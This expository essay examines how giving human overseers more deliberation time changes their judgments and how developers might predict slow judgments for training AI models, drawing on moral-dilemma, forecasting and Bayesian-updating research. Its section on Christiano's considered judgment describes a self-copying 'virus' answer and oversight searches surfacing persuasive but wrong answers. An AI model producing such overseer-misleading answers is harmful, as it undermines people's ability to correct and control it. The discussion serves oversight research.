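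Group averages can also hide changes of mind. Suppose 50 out of 100 people would flood the lower level of the submarine, and with more time eight people switch in each direction. The average is still 50%, but 16 people have changed their answers. A developer could use the quick answers to estimate the average opinion, but 16 of them would be wrong as labels for each person's slow judgment. Researchers can detect these switches by asking the same people twice, but not by comparing a hurried group with a delayed one.

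Distracting people is also a risky substitute for giving them less time. *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* also covers experiments by Gawronski and colleagues in which a distracting task made people more inclined to do nothing, but no less sensitive to consequences. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* found instead that a heavier mental load made people more likely to choose the utilitarian option when it required action.

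### A minute's reflection on philosophical cases

Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is, but in surveys many other people say she does. Some philosophers reply that these surveys capture only snap reactions, and that people would come to agree with the philosophers if they reflected carefully.

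In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested that reply in five experiments with just over 1,800 people. They asked about Wanda's clock and three other well-known cases. One group answered as in an ordinary survey. Each of the other groups got one encouragement to think harder: a forced wait of 40 to 60 seconds, the promise of double pay for the right answer, a warning that they would have to explain themselves, or a mathematical puzzle to solve first.

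More reflection changed almost nothing. Kneer and colleagues compared a more reflective group with an ordinary one 18 times and saw signs of an effect twice, both in a repeat of the clock experiment. Both times the more reflective group was further from the philosophers' answer. Only the effect of double pay was statistically significant on its own, and it may have been chance, because the first version of the experiment had shown signs of the opposite result. People who took longer without being told to also gave much the same answers as those who responded quickly.

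The experiments could have missed small effects, but these wouldn't close the larger gaps. In another case, a student called Kate forgets that she learned a date, then hesitantly gives it correctly in an exam. In the ordinary survey, more than 80% of people said Kate knew the date, while only about 30% of those asked about belief said she believed it. Most philosophers think you can't know something without believing it.

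The experiments leave open whether a more demanding kind of reflection would change people's judgments. A minute was about twice as long as people needed to read a case at leisure. Antti Kauppinen, one of the philosophers who defend reflection, has in mind a conversation in which someone varies the example, draws out implications and asks for reasons. Kneer and colleagues say they didn't test this. Their results are a good reason not to add a second minute of solitary thought about a short story, but they don't show how an hour with a good questioner would affect people's judgments.

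### Time to weigh an argument

Extra time made a difference in an experiment that gave people an argument to evaluate. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) used a story about consensual incest between adult siblings, which most people condemn even when they struggle to explain why. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had more time to deliberate.

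When more time helps overseers tell strong arguments from weak ones, the developer gets a different benefit from a shift in average opinion. If overseers can't tell them apart in the time allowed, training won't reliably favor the strong ones. Debate judges have the same problem, since they also have to evaluate arguments against a deadline.

How people use the extra time can also affect their judgments. In another experiment by Paxton and colleagues, people who first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. But *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms and no more sensitive to consequences. Both groups had reflected more than usual, so an instruction to "think carefully" doesn't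 specify the kind of reflection, which can affect the label.

Neither change shows that the later answers were better. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticizes the assumption that slow, deliberate thinking is correct by definition. Taking longer to reach the utilitarian answer to the submarine dilemma would not make it more correct, and people often reach it quickly.

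### Months of argument about existential risk

Experiments rarely give people much longer to deliberate. The best evidence comes from a four-month tournament on existential risks, which include human extinction, that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which 169 people made forecasts and explained them. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

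The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views despite four months of discussion.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with a smaller group, chosen because they disagreed about AI. It recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, mainly superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. After weeks of structured exchange, the two groups were still far apart. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal article on this work, and its full title mentions "the limits of adversarial collaboration", the method of having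 opponents investigate a disagreement together.

With a gap this wide, the choice of overseer can matter far more than the time budget. A model that learned the concerned group's judgment would give a probability about 170 times as high as one that learned the skeptics' judgment. A panel doesn't remove the problem, because its median could depend mostly on how many people from each side the developer invited.

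The two studies are weaker evidence of how much any one person's views change. As with the moral dilemmas, two groups can stay equally far apart while individuals within them change their minds. FRI also selected the 22 participants for their disagreement, so an ordinary panel might converge more easily. A four-month study also involves much less than four months of thinking.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI scored the forecasts on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. A developer therefore can't easily choose between the two groups based on their record, and accuracy about 2025 may be only weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

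Both groups had discussed AI for months in 2022 but still underestimated its progress, especially the superforecasters. Language models scored significantly higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By 2025, participants could have corrected those forecasts in minutes by looking up the scores.

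### More thought or more information?

These studies differed in what people could do with the extra time. People doing Fermi estimates could only think, people judging political claims could also search for information, and forecasters heard each other's arguments. A developer needs to know which of these activities changed people's judgments.

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) kept the information the same. They showed 128 people 60 choices between two stocks, with predictions from four experts and each expert's past accuracy. In one choice, an expert who is right 87% of the time favors stock A, while two who are right 76% and 60% of the time favor stock B. The fourth expert rates the stocks equally. If the experts make their mistakes independently, the prediction for A gives odds of 0.87/0.13, or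 about 6.7 to 1, and the two predictions for B give odds of (0.76/0.24) × (0.60/0.40), or about 4.8 to 1. So A is the better choice, even though more experts prefer B.

Forst and Glöckner told half the participants to decide intuitively and quickly, and the other half to take their time. The slower group made choices closer to this calculation, although both groups seemed to combine the evidence in the same way. So further thought alone can improve a person's judgment when everything they need is already on the screen.

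To separate the two effects, write h(T, I) for one overseer's answer to a fixed question after time T with information I. Let t be a short time, and let I₀ and I₁ be the information without and with some extra source. Then the whole revision splits into

h(T, I₁) − h(t, I₀) = [h(T, I₀) − h(t, I₀)] + [h(T, I₁) − h(T, I₀)].

The first bracketed term is the effect of more thought, and the second is the effect of more information once the overseer has time to use it.

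Suppose a reviewer rates a summary of a machine-learning paper at 80 out of 100 after ten minutes with the paper. After four hours with only the paper, the rating would be 75. After four hours with the paper and its code, it would be 20, because running the code exposes a serious error. Extra thought accounts for 5 points of the drop and extra information for 55. But the code would make no difference to a reviewer with only ten minutes, who couldn't run it. The strong argument in Paxton and colleagues' experiment was likewise useful only with enough time.

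A developer can measure this by giving different reviewers different combinations of time and material. Using the same reviewer for every combination doesn't work, because a reviewer who finds the error in one will already know about it in the next.

### Choosing T for different kinds of question

Five minutes is a reasonable starting point for an estimate that depends only on what the overseer already knows. Accuracy in the pilot improved by 20 percentage points between 5 and 320 seconds. The developer should check confidence separately and give more time to people who use it well, since the extra minutes did not reduce squared error for everyone.

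Factual claims are different because the answer is often in a source the overseer hasn't found. The pilot gives little reason to have amateurs with a search engine spend much more than three minutes on each political claim. Before paying overseers to spend an hour on a claim, a developer could try better sources or a professional fact-checker.

If a developer only wants the average moral verdict on a short story, paying the overseer to think alone for another minute is probably a waste of money. More time makes more sense if the overseer will spend it on arguments, objections and discussion. The developer should then record which arguments the overseer saw, because other arguments might have led to a different verdict.

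For forecasts about the distant future, the FRI studies suggest putting less effort into further rounds of discussion and more into choosing the overseers and reporting how much they disagree. Asking again after important new evidence would also be better than extending the original deliberation by another month.

The hardest case, and perhaps the one developers care about most, is judging a research summary, a lecture or a plan, which an overseer might spend hours checking. The pilot and the 2018 dataset stop at nine minutes, and the forecasting studies ran for weeks or months, so none of them shows whether four hours is much better than one.

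The sample specification for research summaries would help fill that gap, because reviewers also record ratings before the four hours are up. It should also have some reviewers give a rating only at four hours, just as Bago and De Neys's comparison group answered only once. If these reviewers' ratings differ from the other reviewers' four-hour ratings, recording the early ratings probably affected the later ones.

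## Whether judgments converge as the time grows

Suppose a developer gives reviewers 16 hours instead of 4 to rate research summaries, and the ratings barely change. Saying that the reviewers' judgment has converged could mean that each reviewer has stopped changing their mind, that the reviewers agree with each other, or that they would have given the same ratings if they had read the code before the paper.

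### Three kinds of convergence

Convergence within one person means h(q, u, T) stops changing as T grows. Convergence between people means different overseers reach the same answer. Convergence between starting points means one person would reach the same answer if they had started with a different first impression or met the same considerations in a different order.

None of these guarantees either of the others, as three imaginary pairs of reviewers show.

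| How both reviewers judge a claim | Does each settle? | Do they agree? | Same answer in any order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They weigh the same limited evidence correctly, but one starts at 20% and the other at 80% | Yes | No | Yes |
| They stick with the first argument they hear, and both hear the same one first | Yes | Yes | No |
| They side with whichever side has more arguments, but new arguments keep arriving and the lead keeps changing | No | Yes | Yes |

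In the first row, suppose the evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This doubles each reviewer's odds, taking one from 20% to 33% and the other from 80% to 89%. Enough further evidence would bring them together, but for some questions there isn't any. The forecasters who argued about existential risk for four months may have been in this position. Many of them had settled on a view, and the two groups were still far apart.

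The second row is the most dangerous for a developer. Both reviewers' judgments are stable and agree, so the labels look excellent, and only changing the reading order would reveal the problem.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, because each piece multiplies the odds by some number and multiplication gives the same result in any order. Zhao (2022), in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, develops a broader theory whose key axiom is that order shouldn't matter when the pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict each other.

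The order of evidence can change people's final judgment if they give too little weight to what they believed before the latest evidence, a bias called base-rate neglect. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and sees four pieces of evidence. Two should double the odds and two should halve them, so the right final answer is 50%. But before each update the reviewer takes the square root of the current odds, which is one way of giving the earlier view half its proper weight. The reviewer then ends at 31% if the favorable evidence comes first and 69% if it comes last.

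More time doesn't remove the effect of reading order. In the model in *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019), a person's beliefs reflect the most recent signals and don't converge. A developer can easily check for order effects by giving half the reviewers the code first and the other half the paper first. If the two halves give different ratings after four hours, the reading order is part of the training target, even if the specification doesn't mention it.

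### How much should a rational judge change their mind?

Nobody can watch a reviewer deliberate forever, but the changes of mind so far give some indication of whether the reviewer is handling evidence sensibly. Write p for someone's probability now and p′ for their probability later. If they follow Bayes' rule, the average of p′ over everything they might learn has to equal p:

E[p′] = p.

Someone who expects to be 80% confident in a claim tomorrow already has reason to be 80% confident in it today. They can expect their confidence to change, but not in a particular direction.

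Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. They measure movement by the squared change, (p′ − p)², and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Some algebra gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

For a rational judge, p′ averages p, so the right side averages zero and expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, and someone who becomes very certain with hardly any movement is probably underreacting.

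Their example uses two tosses of a fair coin and the claim that both will land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

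The equation also implies that a single rational judge's opinion converges. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so expected movement over any length of time is at most the starting uncertainty, which is at most 0.25. Each change of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the movement, so on average such a judge makes at most 25 changes of that size or larger, however long they deliberate. They may still not reach the truth, because they may never see the evidence that would reveal it.

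Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Forecasters who changed their probabilities a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so a developer could use the test to help choose overseers.

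### Running the test on Alice

For example, Alice's probability for the Romney claim, one of the four political claims, goes from 50% to 40%, 20%, 25% and finally 0%. Her movement is therefore 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.25² = 0.115, and her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero.

| Claim | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 0.115 | 0.25 |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 0.135 | 0.25 |
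| The Keynesian response is right | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Alice moved much less than her gain in certainty would predict. Hundreds of rows like these from a real person would suggest that the person underreacts to evidence, but Alice's four rows are invented, and four real ones would be too few. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement is at least 3, almost nine times Alice's total. A rational judge can easily produce four rows like hers if the evidence on a claim happens to point the same way each time. The Keynesian row isn't evidence for or against her, because the right side of the equation is zero for any change that starts at 50%.

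A larger dataset could also mislead. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A reviewer might change their judgment too much after each minor stylistic flaw and too little after a fatal error. The two mistakes push the total in opposite directions, so the reviewer could pass the test while making both.

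A judgment that fails the test may still settle. *Divisible Updating* describes people whose stated beliefs are a distorted version of correct ones. Someone might say 70% whenever the evidence supports 60%. Such stated beliefs break the rule that E[p′] = p. But if the distortion is continuous and leaves 0% and 100% unchanged, the stated beliefs still converge to the truth whenever the correct beliefs do.

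This form of the test works only for probabilities of claims that are true or false. For an estimate of a quantity, expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance, and the variance can't be determined from the estimate alone. If reviewers rate summaries from 0 to 100, the developer would also need to ask them how uncertain they are.

### An ideal reasoner that only thinks

Bayes' rule covers learning from evidence, but a lot of deliberation is working out what follows from what one already knows. A perfect Bayesian can't do this, because they already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. A sensible person asked for the probability that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 will say 10%, and will change that answer after computing the digit, without observing anything new about the world.

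*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for this kind of uncertainty. It assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises the probabilities day by day as a slow process proves theorems. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so at 40% the algorithm will buy or sell the share for 40 cents. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount.

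This requirement implies that the probability of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising back above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, making at least 20 cents a round with no more than 40 cents at risk. The trader's profits would grow without limit, which the requirement rules out.

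Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of E[p′] = p for pure thought. For any sequence of sentences that a computer can generate efficiently, the inductor's current probabilities get ever closer to the probabilities it expects to have on a specified later day. It also learns to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 95%, its current probability for that sentence is at least 95%. The precise theorem allows for paradoxical sentences that refer to the inductor's own future beliefs.

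Another result shows that, although the inductor's beliefs settle, no general rule can tell you when they have. No program can compute, for every provable sentence, a date after which the inductor's probability will stay near 100%. Such a program would let you determine which sentences are provable. You would search for a proof while watching the probability, and if the probability was too low after the date, you would know that no proof exists. But logicians have shown that no program can decide provability for every sentence.

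None of this is evidence that people converge. The theorems apply to reasoners that traders can't exploit, and the forecasters' extra 20% of movement suggests that traders could exploit people by betting that confident forecasts will drift back toward 50%. A steady supply of proven theorems also corrects the inductor, and nothing similar exists for the question of whether a lecture was worth an evening. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, so a developer couldn't learn much from them about the first four hours even if the overseer were a logical inductor.

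### From nine minutes to 36 hours

For people, instead of proving convergence, we can measure how often answers change and extrapolate. In the pilot on political claims, each time limit was three times the one before, and about 5% of answers switched sides when the limit rose from 180 to 540 seconds, the last tripling. Five more triplings would take the limit to 540 × 3⁵ = 131,220 seconds, or about 36 hours.

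If 5% of answers switch at every tripling of the deliberation time, whatever happened before, then about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) switch at least once in five triplings. If the rate instead halves each time, to 2.5% at the next tripling, then 1.25%, and so on, the share that switches at least once stays under 5%.

| Time limit | Switched since 540 s, constant rate | Switched since 540 s, halving rate |
|---|---|---|
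| 27 minutes | 5% | 2.5% |
| 81 minutes | 10% | 3.7% |
| 4 hours | 14% | 4.3% |
| 12 hours | 19% | 4.6% |
| 36 hours | 23% | 4.8% |

Some answers would switch and then switch back. At the constant rate, about 20% of answers would be different after 36 hours than at nine minutes.

The difference matters even more as the time grows without bound. If the switching rate halves each time, about 95% of the nine-minute answers never change again. If it stays constant, people go on switching forever, and the nine-minute answer eventually predicts the current one no better than a coin toss. The same 5% is compatible with each person's judgments converging and with no convergence at all.

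The pilot results don't show whether the rate is constant or halving. It went from 12% to 11%, which looks constant, and then to 5%, which looks like halving. The last drop may only mean that people had stopped working.

The way to learn more that takes the least work is to triple the time limit again, to 27 minutes. About 500 judgments, or 225 hours of work, would usually be enough to tell whether people change their minds 5% or 2.5% of the time, if they use the time and their changes of mind are independent. Four more triplings would still have to be extrapolated, and a curve fitted to Alice's first nine minutes on the Keynesian claim would have missed her later change of mind.

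### Considered judgment as a fixed point

Christiano has a way of defining an endpoint of deliberation that doesn't require anyone to think forever. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* sets it out with Christiano himself as the overseer:

1. Christiano receives a question Q as a file on a computer.
2. He spends a few days on it. He can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends, and he can also consult an oracle, J, which immediately returns an answer to any question he types in.
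3. He writes down his answer. Imagine him doing this for every possible question, living through the same few days each time. His answers together form a new function, R(J).
4. If R(J) gives the same answers as J, then J is his considered judgment.

The condition in the last step is

J = R(J).

Such a J is called a fixed point of R. Christiano has deliberated with all of J's answers available and reached those same answers, so another round would change nothing. He still has only a few days per question. The depth comes from the oracle, since each of its answers results from a few days of deliberation with the oracle.

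Chess is an example of how powerful this could be. To decide whether White can force a win, Christiano asks J about every position White could reach in one move. If J is right about those positions, he will be right about the current one. He can recognize checkmate without help, so the answers become correct first for positions at the end of the game, then for earlier ones, back to the beginning. Few questions divide so neatly into smaller ones, but he could also ask J for the best way to approach a question, or for flaws in a draft answer.

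A fixed point always exists if J can randomize its answers. This follows from Brouwer's theorem, which says that a continuous function from a shape like a line segment or a solid cube to itself must map at least one point to itself. A single yes-or-no question shows what the theorem leaves open. Suppose J says yes with probability x each time someone asks.

| What the person does | Probability that they say yes | Fixed points |
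|---|---|---|
| Says the opposite of J | 1 − x | x = 1/2 |
| Repeats J's answer | x | Every x |
| Asks J three times and goes with the majority | 3x² − 2x³ | x = 0, 1/2 and 1 |

The contrarian in the first row shows why J has to be random. If J always answers yes, the contrarian answers no, and vice versa, so only a coin toss is stable. But repeating the deliberation may never produce that coin toss. If the oracle's answer starts at yes and is replaced by the contrarian's answer after each round, it will alternate between yes and no forever.

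The person in the second row confirms any judgment, so being a fixed point doesn't count in a judgment's favor. In the third row, the final judgment depends on the starting point. An oracle that begins at 60% yes moves to 65%, then 72%, and on toward 100%, while one that begins at 40% moves toward zero. Anyone who ran the process only once would see a judgment settle firmly and might not suspect that another starting point leads to the opposite answer.

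Christiano gives a chess example of this problem. Suppose two positions can each lead to the other, and he forgets that a game can repeat positions. J could then call both positions wins for White, and each answer would support the other.

### The answer that copies itself

Christiano's worst case is a virus, V, a piece of text that makes anyone who reads it answer the question they are working on with V. Suppose J returns V for every question. Christiano consults J, reads V, and writes V as his answer. So J = R(J), and his considered judgment about every question is V.

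He thinks this extreme case is unlikely. He can answer some questions without help and wouldn't answer those with V, and it isn't clear that any text has such power. He thinks milder versions are more plausible, especially if he uses the oracle to search through huge numbers of possible answers, because the search might find one that is very persuasive but wrong.

Christiano's main defense is to use the oracle to check every step of his reasoning in as much detail as he likes, and to ask whether an answer might mislead him before he reads it. This works only if checking removes more errors than it adds. If each check of a long document fixes half the errors and introduces five new ones, the number of errors falls toward ten. If each check still fixes half but introduces 60, a document with 100 errors ends up with about 120. Christiano's intuition is that careful people are in the first case,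 but nobody has measured this for this kind of work. If he is wrong, he would limit the oracle to questions that, like chess positions without loops, eventually lead back to something he can check himself.

The overseer also has to be capable enough to start with. Christiano admits that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He hopes adults are past some threshold, because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" and a few days gives them time to use the answers. A child with a perfect oracle would still play terrible chess, while an adult with one would probably play perfectly. If there is no such threshold, he expects our considered judgment to be wrong too, though probably much wiser than our current judgment.

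Even a good fixed point can still be wrong. Christiano's considered judgment about the exact weight of Mars, for example, will be wrong unless he has the data or can collect it in a few days. He doesn't mind this much, because he wants to ask the machine what to do, and the right answer may be to run an experiment. Whether anyone could train a predictor to approximate J is a separate question.

### Is there a single endpoint?

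Considered judgment can have many fixed points, and some philosophers suspect that careful reflection on values also has many endpoints. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, discusses the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value, though it is difficult to say which idealized version that would be.

Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. If your reflection includes the novel, you end up an egoist who thinks the book was a revelation; otherwise, you remain an altruist who thinks it is brainwashing. Either way, your view has settled and you approve of the process that produced it.

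Giving your idealized self all the facts may not help, because you could learn the same facts in different orders and end up with different values. Facts alone also don't determine how to resolve a conflict between two things you care about. Carlsmith considers letting your present attitudes choose the procedure, but those may conflict too, and you might be making a mistake that better reflection would correct. Letting your idealized attitudes choose it is circular, which is a form of the same weakness that J = R(J) has. Almost any procedure could win the approval of the attitudes it produces, including one that brainwashes you into caring only about paperclips, because afterwards you would be glad that it had.

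No amount of deliberation time is a natural place to stop. If the standard is what ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, someone can always ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Carlsmith concludes that you can't keep trying forever to approximate the person you would become, and that some of your values have to come from choices you make yourself.

The argument shows that a unique endpoint isn't guaranteed, but Carlsmith allows that many procedures might still lead to similar endpoints. Even if they don't, hardly any plausible version of you would want to spend its life eating bricks, and partial agreement of this kind could be useful to a developer. If reviewers reject a plan whatever order they read the material in, and still reject it after 4, 16 and 64 hours, the label is fairly safe to use even if their deeper values would never converge.

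Even if each person's judgments settle with more time, people may still disagree with one another. Duettmann (2023), in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, warns against hoping for universal moral agreement and thinks there may be as many reflective equilibria as individuals. One reader replied that even a single person might never reach one, because reflective people keep revising how they understand their own morality.

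### Does an aligned system need the endpoint?

Wei Dai and Christiano have argued about what this means for AI. Dai saw two ways to become confident that an AI system deliberates well. Researchers could work out what good reasoning is and show that the system does it, or they could define it by what a group of people would conclude in a safe and supportive environment and show that the system's conclusions are close enough.

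Dai doubted that anyone could do the second in time. For philosophical questions, nobody can collect the group's eventual conclusions to compare with the system's. The group would probably spend a long time deciding how to deliberate, and might later change its rules. A developer would have to predict where this leads, and the outcome might depend on the question or on who was in the group.

Christiano replied that an aligned system has to be competent and has to help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they choose. It doesn't need to share the preferences they would have on reflection. People could then spend centuries working out their values, or never agree, without the system having to know the result in advance.

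Dai wasn't satisfied, because a system that can't work out what he would value on reflection seems to lack one kind of competence and may lack others. Christiano answered that he is happy to trust his future self to use a toaster or a relativity textbook made by someone else, without a philosophical theory of how the maker thinks. Dai pointed out that people have a lot of experience with toasters and textbooks, and that a subtle mistake in a textbook is fairly harmless today but might not be if other, much more intelligent AI systems were looking for mistakes to exploit.

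Christiano's reply makes the developer's job easier. The overseer's judgment at a finite T is enough to train a system that leaves people in control, if it reliably identifies actions that would take control away. The developer doesn't need the limit of the overseer's judgment about what is good. It is therefore most useful to test whether judgments converge on which actions would take control away. If reviewers often say after four hours that a plan leaves people in control, and after 40 hours that it doesn't, then four hours is too short, even if their other ratings are stable.

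The reply is weaker for decisions that people can't revisit. A system that helps a government draft a law can leave the deeper questions open, because a later parliament can repeal the law. Someone deciding whether to let a species die out can't wait for reflection to finish, so the developer's choice of budget will permanently affect the outcome.

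## Collecting slow judgments and training a model to predict them

One reviewer who spends four hours on each research summary can rate about 500 in a year of full-time work. That may be enough to test a model, but RLHF requires a score for every answer the model generates during training, and there can be millions. A developer who wants to use four-hour judgments as the reward therefore needs a predictor, a model that estimates the slow judgment without anyone spending the four hours.

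### The basic procedure

Building a predictor takes five steps:

1. Sample questions like the ones the predictor will face.
2. Ask each person for a judgment at several increasing budgets, such as ten minutes, one hour and four hours.
3. Set some of the slow judgments aside for testing.
4. Train the predictor on the rest of the data, which will contain many quick judgments and few slow ones.
5. Compare its predictions with the slow judgments from step 3.

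Write ĥ(q, u, T) for the prediction. If the test set contains n pairs of a question and a person, the score is the mean squared error,

(1/n) Σ [h(q, u, T) − ĥ(q, u, T)]²,

and lower is better. When the predictor can't tell what someone will say, its best prediction by this measure is the average of the possible answers. If a reviewer is equally likely to rate a summary 0 or 80, the predictor should say 40, even though the reviewer never would. This suits Christiano's approval-directed agent, which needs the expected rating of each action.

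In Evans's slides, quick judgments serve as extra but unreliable labels during training, and they can also give the predictor a starting point on each new question once it is in use. The starting point makes prediction easier, but a person has to supply it, and people can't spend ten minutes on each of a million outputs.

Evans and colleagues had to collect their own data because existing collections of film reviews, paper scores and court verdicts contain no quick judgments from the same people and don't record how long people took. A reviewer's score for an academic paper, for example, could reflect ten minutes of work or two hours.

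### The 2018 experiment

The volunteers in the 2018 dataset gave a quick, a medium and a slow probability for every question they answered. To simulate the situation of a developer who can collect only a few slow labels, Evans and colleagues hid some of these answers from the algorithms. They called this masking and used three levels of it.

| Masking | Quick answer only | Quick and medium | All three |
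|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Heavy | 90% | 7% | 3% |

For each slow judgment in the test set, they also removed the same person's medium answer to that question, and 80% of the time they removed the quick answer too. So the algorithms mostly had to rely on other people's answers to the question and the same person's answers to other questions.

This resembles collaborative filtering, the problem of predicting how someone would rate a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Two of the algorithms, k-nearest neighbors and singular value decomposition (SVD), were standard methods for that problem. They treated a person's quick and slow judgments as if they came from two different people. Two others used neural networks to learn a description of each person and question. Hierarchical regression, a simpler method, pooled everyone's answers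 to a question and fitted a trend over time, without using the question's wording or who gave which answer.

| Mean squared error | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy | Political, no masking | Political, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| K-nearest neighbors | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Better neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
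| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| The truth, hedged | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With every slow label available, hierarchical regression reduced the error on Fermi questions by 29% compared with always guessing 50%. With heavy masking, which left slow labels for only 3% of the training pairs, it still reduced the error by 17%. This is mildly encouraging for training with few slow labels. On political claims, the reductions were only 10% with every slow label and 7% with heavy masking.

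### Why knowing the truth made the predictions worse

The second-to-last row shows a model that predicts everyone will assign 100% to true claims and 0% to false ones. It did much worse than always guessing 50%.

Let z be the probability that a person gives to the correct answer. The truthful model's squared error is (1 − z)², and the error from guessing 50% is (z − ½)². The difference is

(1 − z)² − (z − ½)² = ¾ − z.

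So the truthful model loses whenever people give the correct answer an average probability below 75%. In the table, the difference on Fermi questions is 0.216 − 0.138 = 0.078, so the average was about 67%. On political claims, it was just under 65%.

A better way to use the truth would be to predict 67% for every true Fermi claim and 33% for every false one. Evans and colleagues tested a hedged model like this (last row), and it did about as well as the best algorithms. On Fermi questions without masking, hierarchical regression beat the hedged model even though it had no access to the truth. People tend to make the same mistakes, so if most volunteers are confidently wrong about a trick question, their answers predict Alice's answer better than the truth does.

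Today's language models could probably answer many of these questions correctly, which the models of 2018 could not. The last row suggests that answering correctly would, by itself, improve the predictions only modestly. Further improvement has to come from learning which questions people find hard, which mistakes they make, and how they differ from one another.

### Why the dataset failed

Quick and slow answers were too similar, and most people answered too few questions for the algorithms to learn how individuals differed. One of the best methods did not use people's identities, which was a bad sign.

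This method also ignored the wording of the questions, which was an even worse sign. A predictor that works only from other people's answers is no use for a question that nobody has answered, and every new output of an AI system raises one. Evans and colleagues also tried language models, but each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the models overfitted, learning quirks of the training data that didn't carry over to other questions. The test did not measure how well a predictor handles new questions, since the same questions could appear in training and in testing. To measure that, a developer should keep some questions out of training entirely.

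The answers also carried little information. People chose from 20 probabilities, and slow answers to true claims mostly fell between 60% and 100%. A rating on a finer scale, a choice among many categories or a written review would give an algorithm more information but would be harder to predict.

The other suggested remedies are practice questions, more answers per person, and millions of questions with mostly quick judgments. Researchers could also record the steps people take, such as their searches and notes, so that a model could learn how people deliberate as well as what they conclude. Ought released the data and code, including a script that generates new Fermi questions without human answers.

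### Dividing a fixed labelling budget

A later slide deck, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, roughly estimates that an expert would need two hours, at a cost of about $100, to judge a lecture properly. For the same money, a developer could buy a dozen ten-minute judgments from the same expert.

Evans's pilot compared two mixtures of quick and slower judgments with the same total cost of human work, one with 9.8 quick judgments for each slower one and the other with 2.3. Evans concluded that paying for time to research and calculate helps the models. But the pilot had only 500 questions per task, and the models were predicting the answer key rather than what a participant would say later.

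The best mixture depends on how closely quick judgments track slow ones. The dependence is easiest to see in a simpler problem, estimating the average four-hour rating of a model's summaries. Suppose reviewers have 1,000 hours. They rate N summaries for ten minutes each, then pick n of those at random and continue to four hours. If r is the correlation between the two ratings and σ² is the variance of the slow ones, a standard result from survey statistics gives the variance of the estimate as approximately

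σ² [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N].

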